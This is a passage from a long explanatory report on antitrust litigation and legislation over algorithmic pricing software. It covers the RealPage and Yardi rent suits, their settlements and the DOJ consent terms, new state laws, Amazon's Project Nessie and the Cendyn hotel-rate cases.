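Crenshaw seems to have recognised this gap, since it shaped his decision not to treat the scheme as per se illegal. The renters had not alleged when each landlord joined, and some landlords had bought the software years before 2016. The renters also had not alleged that the landlords communicated directly. By the renters' own account, clients departed from the recommendations as much as 10% to 20% of the time, and the renters had not alleged that RealPage or the landlords could expel or otherwise punish them for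 it. He also noted that courts hesitate to apply the per se rule to new business practices that economists have not yet studied.

Under the rule of reason, the renters had to show that the scheme could harm competition in particular markets. They alleged that RealPage priced 25% to 53% of the apartments in 33 metropolitan areas. They estimated these figures by taking the share of landlords in each area who used any revenue management software and assuming that two-thirds of them used RealPage's, an assumption based partly on an ambiguous remark by Winn in 2017. Crenshaw left the true figures for discovery. He also accepted that even a modest share might give landlords power over rents, because moving is expensive and most apartments are rented at any given time.

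The landlords could have answered by showing that the software benefited the market, but they mentioned only benefits to themselves, such as higher revenue and less manual work. Crenshaw added that RealPage could presumably provide those benefits without using competitors' confidential data, as it already did for one client, AvalonBay.

The student renters lost because Crenshaw applied the rule of reason. Under the per se rule, they would not have had to prove a market or an effect on rents. Their evidence of an agreement was about as strong as the other renters', and Crenshaw found it plausible for the same reason. Some of their landlords allegedly accepted 98% to 99% of the software's recommendations. But the students also had to define the markets that were harmed. They proposed the whole country and 27 college towns and cities, and Crenshaw found neither plausible, because students have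 to live near their own campus and some of the cities had several campuses miles apart. The students also made no specific allegations about the landlords' market power in any one town. Their estimate that the software raised rents by 10.9% came from four college towns in a single month, August 2023, while the alleged conspiracy had lasted 13 years.

### The suits against Yardi

A year later, a judge in Seattle went further in a very similar case. Renters had sued RealPage's competitor Yardi Systems and ten landlords that used Yardi's program RENTmaximizer. The US Department of Justice (2024) sent the judge, Robert Lasnik, the arguments it had already made on the renters' side in Tennessee. On 4 December 2024, Lasnik refused to dismiss the suit (*Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc*, US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024).

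Lasnik quoted Crenshaw's argument about the data at length and also relied on the 1939 film-distributor case that Judge Rakoff had used against Uber. According to the renters, Yardi advertised that its program could achieve rents above the competitive level, and existing clients praised it for removing the worry that a competitor would undercut them. Lasnik treated the advertising as an invitation to a common plan, which a landlord accepted by signing up, supplying its data and generally following the recommendations, even if it never spoke to another landlord.

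The landlords argued that they had never promised to follow the recommendations. Judge Lasnik would not assume that they had paid for the service and shared their confidential data without intending to use the results. According to A&O Shearman's *Washington District Court Denies Motion To Dismiss In Algorithmic Rent Price-Fixing Case* (2024), he held that collusion through an algorithm can be classic price-fixing, which is illegal per se.

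The two judges mostly disagreed about what the landlords had agreed to do. Crenshaw found it plausible that landlords had agreed to contribute data, but they sometimes rejected the software's recommendations. Lasnik found it plausible that landlords had agreed to let Yardi set the rents. The law firm Morgan Lewis criticised Lasnik's approach in *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims* (2024), because courts normally judge exchanges of information between competitors under the rule of reason. That objection is fair if the landlords only pooled information, but weaker if they also agreed to charge the recommended rents. How often they rejected the recommendations could therefore decide whether the rule of reason applies.

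Lasnik stressed that Yardi could still win by proving that landlords had supplied no confidential data, or had ignored the recommendations too often for an agreement to be likely. Yardi had already won a separate suit in California state court, *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, where a judge concluded in 2024 that its software did not use clients' confidential data to set their competitors' rents. Whether the software pools such data is a factual question that a court can answer by examining the program. Holland & Knight (2024) identify pooling such data as the difference between the rent suits that survived and one of the hotel suits, which failed.

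The Seattle suit has not gone to trial. In October 2026, the court largely denied Yardi's request for judgment without a trial and let the renters seek documents and testimony from the landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*.

### The evidence the courts used

The two judges used the following evidence in deciding whether to let the renters continue.

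| Ruling | Evidence | What the judge made of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tennessee, 2023 | Executives' statements, an earnings call and a RealPage user guide | Supported a shared change of strategy |
| Tennessee, 2023 | RealPage's case study of ECI Group | Significant, but not direct proof |
| Tennessee, 2023 | Accounts from former pricing advisers | Supported the claim that RealPage monitored its clients |
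| Tennessee, 2023 | Analysis of rents and vacancies in four cities | Supported a shared change of strategy |
| Tennessee, 2023 | Graphs of landlords' rents in nine cities | Did not suggest a conspiracy |
| Tennessee, 2023 | Students' analysis of four college towns | Too narrow |
| Tennessee, 2023 | Ohlhausen's 2017 speech | Described a similar scheme as unlawful |
| Washington, 2024 | Yardi's advertising and clients' praise for the program | An invitation to join a common plan |
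| Washington, 2024 | Analyses by Yardi and the renters of rents set with the program | Supported the claim that it raised rents |
| Washington, 2024 | The Tennessee ruling and Ohlhausen's speech | Persuasive |

Neither judge relied on the Q-learning simulations or the German petrol study in finding an agreement plausible. That research was about whether programs can reach high prices without an agreement, so it would have been little help to renters who had to prove one. Ohlhausen's speech was the only part of the earlier debate that had a visible influence.

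### How much the software raised rents

A complaint can survive a motion to dismiss without proof that rents were too high. The best-known attempt to measure the software's effect is *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim. A first version was circulating before Crenshaw ruled. They worked out which property managers had adopted pricing software and when, and compared rents and occupancy at those managers' buildings with those at other buildings.

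Some of the results support RealPage. When demand was strong, managers who used the software raised rents more than other managers and had more empty apartments. When demand was weak, they cut rents more and filled more apartments. A program that simply responds better to demand would produce this pattern.

But Calder-Wang and Kim also found that where more landlords used the software, rents were higher and occupancy was lower. To find out why, they compared a model in which each landlord maximises its own profit with one in which landlords that use the software set rents as if they shared their profits. Each model implies a different markup over the landlord's cost, and subtracting that markup from the observed rent gives an estimate of the cost. If the model is correct, this estimate should not jump merely because a neighbouring landlord has bought the same software. The model with coordination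 fitted the data better. It implied that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent, across some 4.2 million apartments.

In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers built on this method in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*. The council estimated that coordination cost renters in apartments priced by the software an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. It estimated how much coordination would cost if it was happening but did not test whether it was, so its estimate does not independently confirm the earlier finding. The gap between $25 and $70 suggests that the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Both figures depend on estimates of how willing renters are to move to another building when their rent goes up.

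RealPage denies that its software coordinates rents. It told ProPublica that the program prioritizes a property's own supply and demand over competitors' rents, and that it lowers rents when it detects a drop in demand. It also argued that its software was safer than the old practice of having leasing staff phone competitors to ask what they charged. Ric Campo, the chief executive of Camden, blamed high rents on too little housing and compared adopting the software to replacing a typewriter with a computer.

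RealPage's boast that its clients beat the market is more ambiguous than the renters suggest. Sellers outside a cartel often do better than its members, because they benefit from the high price without having to turn customers away. If RealPage's clients earned more than their competitors, better pricing may be part of the reason. But RealPage's defence has a weakness, because better forecasting can occur alongside softer competition and does not require data from competitors' leases. Calder-Wang and Kim's results suggest that both happened, though their test depends on a model of how landlords and renters behave and cannot show whether the landlords had agreed to anything.

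### The settlements

The landlords in the Tennessee case settled, so the renters never had to prove these effects to a jury. In October 2025 the renters' lawyers disclosed agreements worth more than $141 million with 26 companies, including Greystar, the country's largest property manager. The companies also agreed to stop giving RealPage non-public data for its pricing algorithm. More landlords settled later, and in July 2026 the renters' law firms, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced a total of $359.9 million.

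The settlements cover anyone who rented from a landlord at a property licensed for RealPage's pricing software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025. The period begins exactly four years before the *Bason* suit, matching the time limit for antitrust damages. Camden, Bell Partners and ECI, whose executives Crenshaw had quoted, are among the landlords that settled. RealPage is not on the list of settling companies published by Angeion Group, the settlement administrator in *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Angeion describes the conduct terms only as a promise to change business practices in rental housing.

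The court approved the settlements as fair in a filing dated 15 October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). It also dismissed the claims against these landlords with prejudice, so renters covered by the settlements cannot bring them again. Renters have until 29 January 2027 to apply for their share.

The total is large for a lawsuit but small next to the estimates of harm. Divided among the four million apartments that the renters say RealPage priced by the end of 2022, it comes to about $90 per apartment for seven years, before lawyers' fees. At Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month, renters would have overpaid by that much in less than four months. The renters may have accepted a low figure because they doubted they could win. The landlords faced triple damages and years of expensive discovery, so even an innocent company might have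 thought it sensible to settle.

The settling landlords deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether they broke the law. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the jury trial in the District of Columbia's separate suit against RealPage and several landlords, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

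## Government lawsuits and new laws, 2023 to 2026

On 15 November 2023, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting the renters in the Tennessee case, six weeks before Judge Crenshaw issued the first ruling on their claims. In such a filing, the government gives a court its view of the law in a suit between other parties. The department argued that landlords commit a per se violation when they knowingly pool private data in an algorithm and rely on it to set rents, expecting their competitors to do the same.

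Harry First, an antitrust professor at New York University, told Bisnow that the filing supported the renters' right to go forward, but there was "a lot of distance between this and success". Crenshaw declined to apply the per se rule, but Judge Lasnik, who received a similar filing in the Yardi case in March 2024, accepted the argument. Later in March 2024, the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024) in a suit over hotel rooms in Atlantic City. They argued that competitors can fix prices without speaking to each other, even if they remain free to reject the recommended price. The trial judge still dismissed the suit.

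The policy continued after the change of administration in January 2025. That March the department filed a statement in a suit over MultiPlan, a company that helps health insurers decide what to pay doctors and hospitals outside their networks. Mondaq's *DOJ Antitrust Division Continues Interest in Algorithmic Pricing* says the insurers allegedly coordinated through a common formula and a database of their combined pricing data. The insurers are buyers, so the alleged harm is that prices were too low. The department argued that competitors can act together by sharing a starting point for their prices. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* reports that it also argued the per se rule can apply even if competitors "do not always use the algorithm in the same way". Steptoe's *DOJ Doubles Down on Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a senior official, Roger Alford, endorsed the Biden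 administration's earlier actions and called algorithmic price-fixing a high priority. In February 2026 the department filed another statement, in a suit over frozen potato products.

### The Justice Department sues RealPage

A statement of interest takes the government little effort and requires no evidence. In August 2024 the Justice Department went beyond such statements and, together with eight states, sued RealPage in a federal court in North Carolina. Unlike private plaintiffs, the department can demand internal documents before it sues.

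The Justice Department quoted these documents when it announced the suit. RealPage had described its products as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and as helping landlords avoid "the race to the bottom in down markets". One executive thought it was better for everybody to succeed than for landlords to compete in a way that held the whole industry down. Another told a landlord that it could use competitors' data to find where it might raise a rent by $50 in a day instead of $10. A landlord wrote that he liked the product because its algorithm used other subscribers' proprietary data, which he called "classic price fixing".

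These remarks are stronger evidence of purpose than the marketing the renters had quoted, but the department selected them, and they do not measure how much rents rose. The department mentioned no economic research in its announcement.

The US Department of Justice made two claims under Section 1. The first was that landlords had given RealPage confidential data for use in pricing their competitors' apartments. The second was that each landlord, by licensing and using the software, had agreed with RealPage to align its prices with other landlords' prices. In a later filing, the department added that the landlords understood the software was likely to have this effect.

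Neither claim requires proof that the landlords agreed among themselves, which would form the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. But without such an agreement, the department had to proceed under the rule of reason and show harm in particular local markets. It had told the Tennessee court that much the same conduct was illegal per se. Crenshaw's refusal to apply the per se rule may explain why the department was more cautious in its own case.

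The complaint also alleged that RealPage had monopolised the market for rent-setting software, in which it had a share of about 80%. Clifford Chance (2024), in *DOJ and Eight State Attorneys General File Civil Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, noted that the suit was the first to bring such a claim against the company under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers monopolies. The theory was that each new client's data made RealPage's product more attractive to other landlords, so vendors that did not pool private data could not compete.

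In January 2025 the Justice Department added six large landlords to the suit. One of them, Cortland, settled the same day, according to the filings listed on the department's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* page. At least four others settled later.

| Landlord | Proposed federal settlement |
| --- | --- |
| Cortland | January 2025 |
| Greystar | August 2025 |
| LivCor | December 2025 |
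| Willow Bridge | July 2026 |
| Pinnacle | September 2026 |

Greystar agreed to stop using pricing software that relies on competitors' sensitive data and to cooperate with the government (Federal Register, 2025). A judge approved the settlement on 2 March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*).

### What RealPage may still do

RealPage settled with the Justice Department on 24 November 2025, without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty. The judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The terms in the department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguish between running the software and training it. The software runs when it recommends a rent for a particular apartment. RealPage trains it by analysing past data to build the models behind those recommendations,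 such as a model of how likely a tenant is to renew.

When the software runs, it may no longer use private data from buildings with a different owner, with a narrow exception. If a building lacks enough history of its own and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data until the building has two years of records. That data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use it for two competing owners in the same area.

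RealPage may still train its models on competitors' private data if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. For example, it could use a one-year lease that a tenant signed 14 months ago, but generally not a two-year lease signed the same day. RealPage may use data on competitors' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. The three main models may learn how renters differ between states but not between cities or neighbourhoods, and other models must not distinguish even between states.

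The 12-month rule is much stricter than the government's old guidance. Under policy statements from the 1990s, written for health care but followed in other industries, companies could generally share price data through a third party if the data was at least three months old and enough companies contributed. The Justice Department withdrew those statements in February 2023. Doha Mekki, a senior department official, explained that machine learning and pricing algorithms could make older data more valuable to competitors.

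The judgment also changes several features that could have kept rents up even without competitors' data.

| Feature | What it does | New rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-accept | Adopts a recommended rent automatically if it falls within set limits | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| Governor | Limits how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's | The limit must be the same for increases and decreases |
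| Sold-out guardrail | Raises the recommended rent when a building reaches its target occupancy | It may use only that building's information |
| Market range | Shows a minimum and maximum rent based on other buildings | Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall as far below the range as they can rise above it |
| Lease target | Sets the number of leases the program tries to sign | The program may not lower it, except by rounding |

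Suppose the governor lets the program raise a $2,000 rent by up to 5% a day but lower it by only 2%. The rent would then fall much more slowly after a sudden drop in demand than it would rise after an equally large increase. If many landlords use the same setting, none of them cuts rents quickly, so each has less reason to cut its own.

RealPage also may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations, reward its own staff for getting landlords to accept them, or obstruct landlords who override them. The advisers who allegedly monitored landlords' compliance can still discuss a landlord's rents with that landlord, but only using public data and the landlord's own records. RealPage may not discuss pricing strategies at meetings of several landlords, and someone trained in antitrust law must attend those meetings.

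A court-appointed monitor, paid by RealPage, will check compliance for three years and can inspect the software's code. The department can extend the monitoring by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. During the first five years, the department can also ask the court for further remedies if it decides that the terms have not fully repaired the harm.

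### Objections to the settlement

RealPage presented the settlement as approval of its business. In a statement quoted in Multifamily Executive's *RealPage, DOJ Reach Settlement Over Revenue Management Software*, it denied wrongdoing and thanked the Justice Department for being willing to "bless the legality" of product changes the company had been making for over a year.

Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, called the settlement a sham. He told Common Dreams that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" The American Antitrust Institute, a non-profit that also supports stronger enforcement, sent the Justice Department a critical commentary, *Closing Costs* (2026). The department received eight public comments in all. It responded in *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026)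 that the settlement would still provide an adequate remedy.

Hepner is right that landlords who agree on rents break the law whatever data they use, and the judgment doesn't permit such agreements. The harder case is a town where most landlords use RealPage's software without agreeing to anything. They can still get recommendations from the same models, using one another's advertised rents. The French and German authorities had called this alignment through code. Only a few of the judgment's terms address it. For instance, RealPage sometimes invents a demand curve for a building without using any private data, and the judgment bars it from giving the same curve to competing owners in one metropolitan area.

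The judgment also does not require anyone to measure whether rents fall. The monitor will report on whether RealPage follows the terms, and the government must generally keep those reports confidential. Economists will therefore have to infer the settlement's effect from market data, as they did with German petrol stations.

### The state cases

The District of Columbia sued RealPage and 14 landlords in November 2023, nine months before the Justice Department, and Arizona followed in February 2024. The District's case no longer has a trial date. Maryland, Washington, New Jersey and Kentucky filed their own suits in 2025.

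Some states allege more than the Justice Department did. The complaint by the New Jersey Attorney General (2025) alleges that the landlords "Agreed Among Themselves to Forgo Competition". If New Jersey can prove this, it will have established an agreement among the landlords themselves, which the federal suit did not depend on. The Kentucky Attorney General sued RealPage and eight landlords and seeks damages and civil penalties, neither of which the federal settlement with RealPage includes. Greystar has since settled with the state, according to Law360's *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*.

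The states that joined the federal suit did not join the federal settlement with RealPage. RealPage argued that this settlement made the states' claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states asked the judge to reject this argument. LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and the judge entered that settlement in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The settlement's definition of sensitive information, in the Colorado Attorney General's *Consent Judgment* (2026), closely follows the one in RealPage's federal judgment and covers both past and current data.

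### The threat of criminal charges

On 14 May 2026 Daniel Glad, the head of the Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, explained in his speech "Old Crime, New Code" (2026) when using pricing software could become a crime. He called the rim, meaning the agreement among competitors, "the hinge" of these cases. He thought prosecutors could bring criminal charges if competitors understand that the software will use their private data to set one another's prices, and take part on that understanding.

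Glad expected software to make conspiracies easier to prove, because it leaves logs, timestamps and records of every change in settings. Shared software also creates more potential informers, since engineers, data scientists and account managers may know how it works, while perhaps only a handful of executives know about a traditional cartel. In January 2026 the department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million, in a case about online used-car auctions. Such rewards give employees a reason to report a scheme before their company applies for leniency.

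Enforcers therefore rely less on conspirators' confessions than Ohlhausen did in 2017. But neither informers nor logs would reveal an agreement if separate programs had simply learned to keep prices high.

Glad also considered what would happen if competitors fed confidential data to the same large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. He noted that most AI providers train their models on users' inputs by default. He thought the model could become the hub of a conspiracy if competitors knew this and relied on its price advice. In his view, intent lies in a person's decision to contribute to the system and rely on it, regardless of who or what wrote the pricing rule. He said the department was thinking about these questions and stressed that he was not announcing a theory on which it would bring charges.

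No court has tested these ideas in a criminal case. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that the Topkins poster case ended in a plea deal, and that the Justice Department considered criminal charges over rent software before choosing a civil suit. A likely reason is that a criminal case would have required proving an agreement among the landlords beyond a reasonable doubt, while the civil case was designed to succeed without proof of one.

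### Project Nessie

The FTC has gone further than the Justice Department towards challenging coordination without an agreement. The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, mostly over how the company treated sellers on its site. One claim concerned a secret pricing program called Project Nessie.

According to the FTC, Amazon's pricing software, Nessie, predicted which products' prices other online shops would raise if Amazon raised its own. Many of those shops used software that automatically matched Amazon's prices. For example, if Amazon and a rival both sell a toy for $20 and Nessie raises Amazon's price to $22, the rival's software matches it. Amazon then keeps the price at $22, and customers can't buy the toy for less from the rival. The FTC alleges that Amazon made more than $1 billion in extra profit this way. It also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off during its Prime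 Day sales and the Christmas season, when the press and customers paid more attention to its prices, and turned it back on afterwards.

Amazon, however, has said that Nessie was meant to stop its price-matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it scrapped the project years ago because it did not work as intended.

In the rent cases, plaintiffs could point to a shared vendor, contracts and pooled data as signs of an agreement. Nessie involved none of these. The rival shops may not have known that it existed, and they reacted only to prices that anyone could see. Amazon was in a similar position to Ohlhausen's petrol station owner, except that it allegedly had a program to predict where rivals would follow. Nessie also fits Ezrachi and Stucke's "predictable agent" scenario, for which there had been no real case in 2017. It falls short of autonomous collusion, because Amazon's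 employees designed the strategy and the rivals' programs may have followed a simple matching rule.

The FTC could bring this claim because the agency does not depend on the Sherman Act alone. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair methods of competition", even by a company acting alone. Courts have been wary of this power. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against makers of petrol additives, who had separately adopted practices that made it easier to follow one another's prices. The court said that without an agreement, the FTC had to show something more, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any legitimate business reason for the practices.

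The claim therefore depends largely on why Amazon built Nessie. If Amazon used it to get rivals' software to raise prices, as the FTC alleges, that could satisfy the 1984 test. If Amazon built it to prevent price wars between automatic price-matching programs, the claim is much weaker. Judge John Chun let the claim go forward in September 2024 and later scheduled a non-jury trial for February 2027.

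### Cities and states write new rules

Legislators could avoid some of these difficulties by changing the law. In the summer of 2024, San Francisco became the first city to do so, banning the sale and use of software that analyses competitors' non-public data to advise landlords on rents or on whether to leave an apartment empty. The city does not have to prove that landlords agreed to anything, because using the software is itself illegal. Cities including Philadelphia, Minneapolis, Jersey City and Seattle passed bans over the following year.

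New York became the first state to pass such a law, in October 2025. Its ban covers software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning that it collects prices, occupancy figures or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses them with an algorithm, and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations breaks the law, so the state does not have to prove a separate agreement among landlords. Unlike San Francisco, New York made no exception for public data.

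California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed the same month, applies to every industry but changes less. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using one as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm to coerce others into adopting its recommended prices, even without a conspiracy. RealPage's advisers allegedly pressed landlords to justify overrides, and under a law like this, a court would have to decide whether such pressure was coercion.

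The most important change in California may be procedural. Plaintiffs suing under the state's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, a requirement the landlords in Tennessee had asked Crenshaw to impose. The change applies to all conspiracy claims under the state law, with or without software, but federal courts will probably continue to apply the US Supreme Court's plausibility standard.

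Connecticut also banned the use of rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data, in a housing law passed in November 2025. Colorado's legislature had passed a similar ban earlier that year, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it, partly out of concern that it could stop legitimate uses of such software.

| Law | What it bans | Must someone prove an agreement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco, 2024 | Rent software that uses competitors' non-public data | No |
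| New York, 2025 | Rent software that combines several landlords' data, public or private | No separate agreement |
| California, 2025 | Common pricing algorithms used in a conspiracy or with coercion, in any industry | Yes, unless there is coercion |
| Connecticut, 2025 | Rent software that uses competitors' non-public data | No |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (federal bill) | Pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data | The court would presume one |

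Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota introduced a federal bill on pricing algorithms in 2024 and again in January 2025. Under the bill, courts would presume that companies that shared confidential data through a pricing algorithm had agreed to fix prices, unless the companies proved otherwise. Companies would also have to disclose some of their use of pricing algorithms. Neither chamber has passed the bill. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing many rules on AI for ten years, a measure that might have covered the bans on rent software, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

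The political case for these laws rested mainly on the rent controversy. Within weeks of ProPublica's 2022 report, Klobuchar and two other senators asked the Justice Department to investigate RealPage. Supporters of New York's law cited the White House estimate of what the software had cost renters, which was based on the assumption that coordination had occurred.

The laws also cover the conduct in the rent cases much better than the behaviour in the simulations. California's and New York's definitions both require a method or service that several competitors use and that relies on competitors' data. Two shops that each train their own program would fall outside both definitions, even if the programs learned to punish price cuts. Neighbouring petrol stations that bought the same vendor's software could come under California's law, but a plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy or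 coercion.

### Is a recommended rent free speech?

RealPage has challenged some of these laws under the First Amendment. It sued Berkeley, California, in April 2025 over its ban, and sued New York's attorney general that November. The company argues that a recommended rent is advice, which it has a right to give and landlords have a right to receive. It especially objects that New York could punish it for analysing rents that anyone can read on a website.

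RealPage's free-speech argument has some support in earlier cases. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing, and treated the creation and sharing of information as speech. But governments can punish speech that is part of illegal conduct, such as an agreement between competitors to fix prices.

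The answer may therefore depend on what else the state has to prove. California mostly punishes the use of an algorithm in a conspiracy, so its law is fairly safe from challenge. A ban that covers recommendations even without an agreement is more vulnerable, especially if the recommendations use only public data. New York can argue that its law regulates how landlords set rents and affects speech only incidentally, and that a ban limited to private data would miss landlords who align their rents by giving the same program public figures. Hepner made essentially the same objection to the federal settlement. That settlement does not protect RealPage from stricter state or local laws.

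### Europe since 2023

The European Union has relied on its existing law. In 2023 the European Commission revised its guidelines on cooperation between competitors and added a discussion of pricing algorithms. It warned that companies remain responsible for the prices their algorithms set, and that passing sensitive information to competitors through a shared tool can be illegal even without direct communication. Under the guidelines, companies may still adapt to rivals' public prices.

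Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA a new power to require a company to run a test or demonstration of how its systems work. Economists had proposed similar tests for pricing programs. However, the power supports the CMA's supervision of the largest technology companies, so the regulator could not use it for a general inquiry into software at hotels or petrol stations.

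## Two lawsuits over the same hotel software, 2023 to 2026

Guests of casino-hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City filed separate suits in 2023 over the same pricing software. Both groups sued Cendyn, whose Rainmaker programs recommend room rates, along with hotels that used the programs. Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts were defendants in both cities. The Las Vegas guests lost at every stage. The Atlantic City guests also lost at first, but on 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit revived their suit. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls this the first time a federal appeals court has let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss.

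The guests' lawyers alleged in the Atlantic City case, but not in the Las Vegas one, that Cendyn used each hotel's confidential data to recommend rates to that hotel's competitors.

### Las Vegas

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, the Las Vegas guests started with two theories. The first was that the hotels had agreed with each other to charge what the software recommended, a hub-and-spoke conspiracy that would be illegal per se. The second was that the hotels' licence contracts with Cendyn together restrained trade unreasonably, even if the hotels had no agreement with each other.

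A federal court in Nevada rejected both theories in two orders, as Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims* (2025) recounts. In May 2024, the court found that the alleged conspiracy had still not crossed the line "from conceivable to plausible". The guests had not plausibly alleged that confidential information passed from one hotel to another through the algorithm, which the court called a fatal defect.

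The guests appealed both orders but later dropped the conspiracy claim, so the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and other western states, had to decide only whether the licences restrained trade. On 15 August 2025 it held that they did not, reasoning that they were ordinary sales contracts that left each hotel free to set its own rates. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic "Collusion" Theories* (2025) stresses that, under this reasoning, the challenged agreement must itself cause the restraint. If a hotel hires a consultant and raises its rates because the advice seems good, the increase comes from the hotel's own decision, so the contract with the consultant has not restrained trade.

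The American Antitrust Institute urged the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had invented a category of agreements that escape the rule of reason, contrary to the US Supreme Court's 1918 decision in *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. United States*. It also warned that the ruling would exempt competitors' use of shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny, although experts agree the practice can raise prices. The warning is fair for a town where every hotel buys the same program, because rates could rise everywhere in town even though no single contract binds anyone. But a court that accepted the guests' theory might have to examine the sales contracts of any popular product that helps its buyers charge more.

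In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said its analysis "might change" if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared each hotel's confidential information among its customers. In March 2026 the guests asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, and it refused on 20 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The refusal does not set a precedent.

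### What the Atlantic City guests alleged

*Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* combines three suits by people who rented rooms directly from the hotels on or after 28 June 2018. The hotels that defended the appeal belong to Caesars, MGM and Hard Rock. Because the case reached the Third Circuit on a motion to dismiss, the judges had to assume that the guests' account of the software was true.

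In that account, Cendyn installs Rainmaker in each hotel's pricing and booking systems, and the hotel continuously sends the program its current rates and occupancy, including non-public figures. The program analyses these along with the same kind of data from competing hotels that use Rainmaker and other information on supply and demand. Several times a day, it calculates an "optimal" rate for each hotel and automatically loads it into the hotel's system. Rainmaker's GuestREV product handles individual bookings, and its GroupREV product handles large groups.

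The occupancy figures may matter more than the rates, which anyone can look up on a booking site. Suppose a hotel charges $150 and has many empty rooms for next Tuesday. If its competitors are nearly full, late bookers will soon have nowhere else to go, and the hotel doesn't need to cut its rate. If its competitors are half empty too, one of them may be about to cut its own. A hotel on its own has to guess how full its competitors are, but a program with access to everyone's bookings can calculate it.

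The guests say that hotels accept about 90% of the recommended rates, a figure Cendyn has quoted for its clients. A hotel can reject a recommendation, but the guests allege that only selected staff may do so, that Cendyn reserves overrides for times of "need and extreme circumstances", and that Cendyn scores each hotel on how often it uses them.

The guests also quoted people at Cendyn, as the renters had done with RealPage. In a hospitality publication in May 2020, a former vice president of the company encouraged casino-hotels to avoid "the infamous 'race to the bottom'" when competition becomes fierce. According to the guests, Cendyn led discussions with hotel executives about avoiding price wars and let the hotels know that they would all get much higher rates if they all used the program.

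Judge Karen Williams of the federal trial court in New Jersey dismissed the suit in September 2024. She found the complaint much like the one in Las Vegas. The hotels had signed up for the software at different times over 14 years and kept the final say over their rates, and the guests had not alleged that Cendyn "pooled or otherwise commingled" the data. She concluded that the alleged conspiracy lacked a rim, which is an agreement among the hotels themselves.

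### Rates rose while rooms stood empty

On appeal, the guests relied on two kinds of parallel conduct. All the hotels were using Rainmaker by the summer of 2018, and their rates and occupancy then moved in the same way.

| Period | Rooms | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 to 2019 | Occupancy down 8% | Room revenue up about 22% |
| 2019 to 2022 | 5% fewer rooms rented | Rate per room up 25% |

If the number of available rooms had stayed the same from 2017 to 2019, these figures would mean that the hotels earned about 33% more per rented room (1.22/0.92 = 1.326). The increase varied widely between hotels, with average daily rates up by about $15 at Bally's and about $60 at the Tropicana by 2019.

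But the number of rooms changed when Hard Rock opened its Atlantic City hotel in 2018. The opinion does not make clear whether the collective figures include that hotel. If they do, part of the 22% is revenue from a hotel that had no guests in 2017. A large new hotel would also take guests from the older ones, which could explain some of their empty rooms. It would not explain why the older hotels raised their rates, since a new competitor normally pushes prices down.

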